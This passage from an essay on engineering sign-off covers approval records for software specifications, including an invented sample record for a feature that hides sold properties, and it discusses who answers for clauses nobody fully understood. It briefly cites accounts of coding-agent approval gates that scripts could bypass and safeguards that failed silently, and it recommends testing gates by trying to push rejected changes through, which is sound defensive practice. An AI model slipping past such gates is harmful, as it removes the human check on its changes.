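The team should also confirm that the block works. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes an approval queue that scripts could bypass when components were missing, and a safeguard that stopped working when the computer lacked a required program. Jarmak recommends disabling each part of a gate in a safe environment and trying to get a rejected change through. For the erasing rule, someone could set up a copy of the platform, leave the backup condition unmet, and try to switch the rule on.

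An approver can choose among the four decisions only if they are free to refuse. If the release date is fixed and the manager will accept only an approval, the manager has made the decision and should sign the record.

### A model approval

A colleague can't tell from "Reviewed and approved" which parts anyone understood. This invented record covers the feature that hides sold properties, and is short enough that engineers could write one like it for every important specification.

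| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Specification | Hiding sold properties, version 4, 4 December 2026 |
| Decision | Approved with one condition |
| Understood | R. Halvorsen, engineer, wrote rules for hiding a property and for what tenants still see before reading the draft. Halvorsen compared them with clauses 1 to 9 and settled the differences with two owners. |
| Only tested | Address search, clause 10. The right property came up for 97 of 100 misspelt addresses from past searches. Nobody on the team can explain the similarity limit of 0.3. |
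| Taken on trust | The six-year period for keeping tenants' records, clause 11. T. Becker, the company's lawyer, confirmed it. Halvorsen did not check the law. |
| Condition | The rule that erases records stays switched off until L. Moreau restores last week's backup and finds ten chosen leases in it. |
| How good the checks are | In October, Halvorsen's review and the owners' test cases together found 16 of 20 faults planted in an older specification. |
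| Who answers for it | Halvorsen for clauses 1 to 10 and for how all the clauses fit together. Becker for the legal period. M. Duarte, product manager, for the decision to release. Halvorsen and Duarte can each stop the release. |
| What reopens it | Any change to clauses 1 to 11, a change in the law on tenants' records, use of the address formula for anything except search, or a tenant losing access to a lease |

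The entry on what Halvorsen understood describes work that a colleague could ask about. A statement like "Halvorsen fully understands clauses 1 to 9" would be harder to question and easier to write without doing the work. The test entry gives the number of failures so that someone can decide later whether three in a hundred is still good enough.

ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) supports recording the reasons for decisions. The institute, part of an association of American engineering companies, interviewed 21 people, including engineers, clients, lawyers, insurers and licensing officials. The interviewees generally saw no need to document every exchange with an AI system, but they thought firms should be able to explain how AI contributed, how engineers reviewed its output, which assumptions the engineers accepted or rejected, and how they reached the final decision.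 The model approval covers most of this in a page, and the team can keep the rejected options with the specification.

The events that reopen an approval must be ones somebody will notice. "If circumstances change" is too vague to prompt anyone to look at the record again. A tenant who loses access to a lease will complain, and support staff can pass the complaint to Halvorsen if they know about the entry. Jarmak also recommends rechecking who can stop or reverse an action whenever permissions or recovery methods change. If Halvorsen moves to another team and can no longer stop the release, the record should name someone who can.

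### Whether one signature can cover what nobody followed

Nobody on the team knows why the address formula uses a limit of 0.3, yet Halvorsen answers for it. Whether that is reasonable depends on what signing means, which can be either stating that the clause is right or promising to answer for the decision to use it.

Halvorsen can't honestly base the first statement on understanding, because nobody understood the formula. The test results support a weaker statement, that the search finds the right property for nearly all the misspellings staff tried. A signature would add no evidence that the formula works if nobody had understood or tested it.

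The promise is different, because people regularly answer for things they don't fully understand. A restaurant owner is responsible for serving spoiled fish even if only the supplier could have known how long it had been out of the refrigerator. Such rules make sense because they give the customer someone to turn to and the owner a reason to choose suppliers carefully. The people interviewed by the ACEC Research Institute similarly said that engineers and their firm remain responsible when they use AI, as with any other tool.

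The main objection is that responsibility without control is unfair and doesn't prevent harm. Jarmak argues that after an incident, organisations often blame whoever approved the action or happened to be on call, even if that person could not have stopped it. Control requires the authority to intervene, access to the relevant information, the tools to act, and enough time. If any of these is missing, Jarmak would either provide it or move the responsibility to someone who has all four. Jarmak acknowledges that this principle has little direct evidence behind it, but it follows from what responsibility is supposed to achieve, since blaming an engineer who had ten minutes to approve eighty clauses won't make the next specification safer.

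The two views are compatible if the signature covers a decision that the signer controlled. Halvorsen knew that nobody could explain the limit, had time to test it, and could have refused the formula or asked for a simpler search. It is fair to hold Halvorsen responsible for accepting the formula on that evidence. If the team had hidden the gap, or if Duarte had ordered the release before the test, much of the responsibility would be theirs.

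An engineer might try to exploit this by listing every difficult clause as taken on trust. The list would be honest, but the decision to approve could still be negligent. If Halvorsen had not asked a lawyer before accepting the rule that erases tenants' records, the approval would show that Halvorsen knew nobody had checked the period and accepted the rule anyway, making blame harder to avoid.

Licensed engineers have less freedom. Licensing officials interviewed by the ACEC Research Institute expected engineers to know enough to evaluate AI-assisted analyses independently before certifying them. By that standard, licensed engineers should not certify a safety calculation that nobody understood, even if they admit this in the accompanying note.

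Dividing responsibility among several people solves part of the problem, since Becker can vouch for the legal period and Halvorsen can't. But each person might approve their own clauses while the combination is wrong, as with the rules on erasing records and keeping backups, so one person has to be responsible for how the parts fit together. That person needs to know which data the address formula uses and what happens when it returns the wrong building, but doesn't need to understand the formula itself.
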